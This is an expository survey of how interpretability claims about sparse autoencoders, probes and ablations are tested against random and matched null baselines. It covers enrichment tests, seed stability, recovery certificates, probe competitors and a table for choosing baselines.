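A model can pass a test without containing any information about the system it is meant to describe. In physics, for example, researchers often replace a complicated system with a few variables, and they commonly require these variables to predict their own future. A model that maps every state to zero satisfies this requirement perfectly, since zero stays zero. It passed on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems and failed on the other five only because the calculation produced undefined values. When the model also had to preserve chosen observable quantities, it failed on all 129.

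Comparisons between neural networks can have the same flaw. Suppose someone accepts a linear map from one language model's representations to another's if either its predictions or a similarity score called CKA is good enough. CKA compares the two sets of representations without using the map, so randomly rotating the map doesn't change the score. This criterion accepted 12 of 20 nulls. The team then perturbed one model, used the map to carry the perturbation over to the other, and compared the changes in their outputs. This test rejected every null and accepted the real map in all four pairs of models. Judging concept names by a classifier's accuracy is the same mistake as judging the map by CKA, because renaming the concepts doesn't change the accuracy.

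### Sixteen nulls rejected, half the features supported

The same study includes a test of sparse autoencoders that rejects all its nulls. The team trained TopK autoencoders on four layers of small Pythia models and named each latent after the next token that was most over-represented where the latent was active. The *enrichment* is

$$\frac{P(\text{token} \mid \text{active})}{P(\text{token})},$$

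and the test accepts a name if this exceeds 4. There were four nulls per layer: a random direction, a learned direction with its entries scrambled, a learned direction with added noise, and a latent that was almost never active. None of the 16 scored above 1.2, so the null acceptance rate was zero.

The study acknowledges that these nulls were too easy to reject. Even the noisy copies scored only 1.0 to 1.2, while the original latents scored 137 to 187. This may be partly because the random, scrambled and noisy directions had no sparsity constraint. By Bayes' rule, the enrichment equals $P(\text{active} \mid \text{token})/P(\text{active})$, so it cannot exceed $1/P(\text{active})$. A projection that is positive on half of all tokens therefore cannot score above 2. A fairer null would be active as rarely as the latent it replaces.

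Passing the enrichment test shows that a latent is active before a certain token. To find out whether it helps the model predict that token, the team removed the latent's contribution and measured how much the prediction loss rose. Let $\Delta L_C$ be the rise at positions where the named token $C$ comes next, and $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ the rise elsewhere. The ablation contrast is

$$S_f = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}\left[\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}\right]},$$

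where SE is the standard error of the difference. If the loss rises by 0.30 before the named token and by 0.02 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.1, then $S_f = 2.8$. The ablation supports the name if $S_f$ exceeds 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ is positive. The subtraction matters because removing almost any active latent does some damage.

The *consequence agreement rate* is the share of accepted candidates that also pass such an independent test. It was 0.45 for 405 highly enriched latents. The controls were other latents from the same layer that were active about as often and as strongly but had different top tokens. When tested on the selected latent's token, they had a rate of 0.005.

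The control rate makes the method look slightly better than it should, because each selected latent was tested once, while its control counted as a pass only if most of three controls passed. With only the first control, the rate is 0.02, close to the 2.5 per cent of irrelevant latents that should exceed 1.96 by chance. This is still far below the selected latents' rate of 0.45, so enrichment does carry information about what a latent does.

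Some of the other 55 per cent of latents may have misleading names, but the ablation test can also miss real effects. To check how often it does, the team ablated directions that should affect the named token by construction, taken from the gradient of that token's score. In the smaller Pythia model, the test detected 90 per cent of these directions, and the agreement rate for named latents was 0.40. In one layer of the larger model, removing the directions usually damaged other predictions more than the named one, so the check cannot show how often the test misses real effects there.

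Activating latents where they are normally inactive supported 65 per cent of the names, and 70 per cent passed at least one of the two interventions. This experiment had no matched controls, so some of the additional successes may be due to general disturbance. The figures also exclude 191 latents that could not be tested because their token was too rare in the test text. Of these, 118 had the token "send", which came from "Townsend" in a single article. If all untestable latents count as failures, the agreement rate for ablation falls to 0.31.

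Rejecting nulls is necessary because a test that random directions also pass cannot support a feature's name. But rejection rules out only the nulls that were tested. A latent can be far more informative than a random direction and still have little effect on the prediction it is named after.

### Comparing a latent with its neighbours

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* reached a more negative conclusion using matched latents. The model is a small network that forecasts the volatility implied by the prices of options on SPY, a fund that tracks the US stock market. Its inputs have known meanings, which makes the names easy to check. The usual procedure found five families of concepts that were stable across seeds: the option's strike price relative to the market price, the level of the market, interest rates, and two measures of the earlier shape of the volatility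 curve. Probes on the latents also predicted four known quantities, with $R^2$ between 0.27 and 0.49.

The team then intervened on single latents and compared the change in the forecast with the change from randomly chosen latents. The strike-price family had effects 4.49 times the baseline, while the other families were at or below it. An interaction between strike price and one of the curve measures also passed, with $p = 0.030$ against 300 random pairs. This is weak evidence, because five families form ten pairs, and if the team tested them all, at least one would reach this level by chance about a quarter of the time.

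The study concludes that the concepts an autoencoder encodes and the concepts the model uses are different sets. This goes a little too far, because the random latents were also learned, and most of them presumably affect the forecast. A family that only matches the random baseline still affects the forecast about as much as a typical latent does. The result does show that the four names don't identify anything especially important to the forecast.

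Comparison with matched random latents can also support a claim. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's activations off course and counted how often the model corrected itself. Ablating 26 latents associated with self-correction reduced the rate from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. Ablating random latents, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, raised it slightly, to 4.2 per cent. The prompts and random seeds were the same, so the drop is unlikely to be a general effect of ablating active latents.

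Some probes and ablations disagree simply because they cover different token positions. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined 548 cases in which ablating a latent had a noticeable effect. In 213 of them, the latent was never active on the final token, which was the only one the probe read. A comparison of the two methods should therefore use the same positions for both.

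### Training again from another seed

If an autoencoder finds features that belong to the language model, a second training run should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired each latent in one autoencoder with exactly one in another to maximise the total cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings agreed and both cosines were at least 0.7.

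Training runs shared 42 per cent of their features for a dictionary of 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, and 30 per cent for one of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of latents appeared in only one run. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Autoencoders with the older ReLU design had more overlap than those with TopK.

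This agreement is far above chance, because random directions in a space this large almost never have a cosine similarity as high as 0.7. So the shared features must come from the data, the language model or the training procedure.

Agreement between seeds doesn't show which of these three is responsible. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, gives the same answer on every run because it has no random start, but its components need not mean anything. Agreement can also be an artefact of the setup. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope autoencoders started from the same seed, which probably helped an earlier study match features across layers. In the volatility model, all five concept families were stable across seeds, but only one had an unusually large effect.

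A latent can be meaningful even if it does not recur across training runs. One latent, for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, had an interpretability score of 0.865, but its cosine similarity with its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. Still, latents found in more runs scored higher on average. Runs may find different latents because each has room for only some of the useful ways to divide up the representations. Paulo and Belrose therefore treat a dictionary as a practical decomposition and do not claim that it lists the features the model uses.

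A close match in direction also doesn't guarantee the same effect. Li writes the relative squared difference between the contributions of two matched latents as

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho ,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between their directions, $\rho$ the cosine between their activity patterns, and $r$ the ratio of their overall activity. With $c = 0.95$, $\rho = 0.7$ and $r = 1$, the difference is 0.67, far above Li's limit of 0.25. Two latents can therefore point almost the same way but be active on different parts of an image. In one layer of DINOv2, 208 of 512 pairs failed Li's ablation test even though their encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7. When Li assigned the matches at random among trained latents, none of 4,608 pairs passed.

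### Can recovery be guaranteed?

In *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) returned to artificial data, with 384 known features in 100 dimensions, and trained three dictionaries of 1,024 directions from different seeds. As in earlier tests of this kind, a feature counts as recovered if its cosine with at least one of the dictionary's directions reaches a threshold.

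The choice of threshold largely determines the result. At 0.8, the three dictionaries recovered 97 to 98 per cent of the features. At 0.927, a threshold from earlier work, they recovered only 22 to 33 per cent, and 55 per cent of the features were recovered with some seeds but not others. The average of the best cosines, which needs no threshold, was about 0.90 and differed by at most 0.0054 between seeds. A random dictionary of this size would average about 0.33, so the average easily separates trained dictionaries from random ones, but a list of recovered features depends heavily on the run.

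Tajfar and Tajfar also proved conditions under which a feature recovered in one dictionary must be recovered in another. One such condition is $\alpha + \beta \le 22^\circ$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the feature and a direction in the first dictionary, and $\beta$ is the angle between that direction and its nearest counterpart in the second. The counterpart is at most $\alpha + \beta$ from the feature, so it meets the threshold of 0.927, which corresponds to an angle of 22 degrees.

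The certificates were never wrong, but they were too conservative to be useful on trained dictionaries. One certified an average of 134 of the 384 features after an artificial dictionary was slightly disturbed, but none between dictionaries trained from different seeds. It also failed between two checkpoints of a single run, because the directions near a typical feature had moved by 21 to 22 degrees and the typical margin was 3 to 4.5 degrees. Such a guarantee needs much more stable training or a far looser threshold.

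### An ordinary probe as the competitor

Beating random features shows little if a simple method does the job better. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether latents help to answer 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, from a language model's representations. As in the earlier probing tests, they fitted a logistic regression to the latents that differed most between the two answers. They compared this with five standard methods, including logistic regression, applied directly to the representations.

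Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose the best method for each question, once with the autoencoder probe available and once without it, then compared the test scores. Choosing by test scores would have favoured whichever set had more methods to try. With plenty of data, the autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 questions, but adding it slightly lowered average performance. With scarce or unbalanced data, adding it gave no average improvement. In head-to-head comparisons, it also did worse than logistic regression when labels were noisy or the test texts differed from the training texts.

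A stronger baseline also weakened an apparent success. Probes on autoencoder latents from the last token beat the baseline on only 2.2 per cent of the questions. Taking each latent's highest value over the whole text raised this to 19.6 per cent, but the baseline probes still used only the last token. When they too could combine information from several tokens, the share fell to 8.7 per cent.

Latents can score below logistic regression without being random, because the regression can use every entry of the representation and doesn't have to be describable in words. In one dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a single latent outperformed logistic regression on the mislabeled examples, perhaps because a classifier that uses only one latent can't easily fit the wrong labels.

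The experiments also show that a latent can classify text accurately even when its name describes it poorly. One latent identified Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was about the names of researchers. Another, named for mentions of living rooms, scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the French translation, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

### Choosing a baseline for a particular claim

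The part to randomise depends on which of the four claims an explanation makes. A fifth row in the table below covers claims about a whole dictionary.

| Claim | Replace with something random | Hold fixed | Compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The features suffice for the prediction | The feature directions | Network, number and norms of features, selection method, readout and its NEC | Accuracy at the same small NEC |
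| The representation contains the property | The labels, and separately the network's weights | Probe, training examples, frequency of each label | Accuracy above each baseline |
| The name fits the feature | The names, among features active equally often | Features, example inputs, explaining and scoring models | Interpretability score and response to edited inputs |
| The model uses the feature | The ablated latent or direction | Inputs, position, size of the change, firing rate | Effect on the named output minus effect elsewhere |
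| The dictionary reflects what the model learned | The model's weights, and separately parts of the autoencoder | Data, dictionary size, number of active latents, training steps | Each metric separately, over several seeds |

Suppose a language model has given the name "yellow belly" to one latent of an autoencoder trained on a bird classifier, and the latent is active on 2 per cent of the photographs. Researchers can test how well the name predicts the latent's activity on new photographs, compared with names borrowed from other latents that are active about as often. They can also repeat the whole naming procedure on an autoencoder trained on a randomised classifier, using the same number of example photographs per latent. If those names score just as well, the score is no evidence of anything the original classifier learned, even if "yellow belly" is correct. Finally, they can repaint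 the belly and, separately, the leaves behind the bird to see which change affects the latent's activity.

Researchers can test whether the classifier uses the latent by subtracting its contribution and measuring how much more the totals fall for yellow-bellied species than for other species. Repeating this with other latents that are active about as often and as strongly gives a baseline. If the baseline is a random direction, the change along it must also be the same size as the change from subtracting the latent. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) removes whole blocks from an image network and uses stricter baselines. Its nulls keep the norm and position of the change, and one keeps the size of every entry and flips only signs.

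A test of the claim that named latents suffice to identify the species would limit named and random features to the same number per species, say five, and use the species labels in the same way when annotating and selecting both. It would include both kinds of random direction that Korznikov and colleagues used, uniform and covariance-matched. If the named latents beat only the uniform directions, this may be just because they lie where the representations vary most.

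A baseline is too weak if the method being tested has an advantage over it that is unrelated to the claim. The enrichment test with its dense projections and the comparison of pooled latents with last-token probes both had this problem. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) gives another example. All 15 autoencoders in the study steered the model better than a random direction of equal norm, which achieved 13.4 per cent of the intended effect. Only two beat the difference between the average representations of two groups, which takes one subtraction to compute. With only the random control, the autoencoders would have seemed worth training.

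A baseline can also be too strong if it still contains the feature being tested. If the controls for "yellow belly" include a latent for yellow breasts, ablating either may have the same effect, and the "yellow belly" latent will seem no more important than the controls. The soft-frozen decoder has a similar problem, since its directions can still learn a lot. Too large an intervention also makes learned and random directions harder to tell apart. In the astronomical model, stronger steering moved the output regardless of direction, and the random control reached 48 per cent.

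An average score over a dictionary can hide differences between the most active latents and the rest. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found that the ten most frequently active latents account for a median of 7.8 per cent of the activity on an input, even in dictionaries with thousands of latents. The latents with the largest shares of activity were also harder to interpret and more redundant. An average that counts every latent equally gives these ten almost no weight, though they appear in many explanations, so it is better to report the score by share of activity as well.

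The number of random draws limits how strong the evidence can be. If a named feature is no different from its controls, it beats all of $N$ random ones with probability $1/(N+1)$. That probability is 25 per cent with three controls, and lowering it to 5 per cent takes 19 controls. The autoencoder also needs to be retrained with different seeds. In the astronomical model, changing only the training seed moved the result by up to 18.4 percentage points, more than the whole effect of the random direction.
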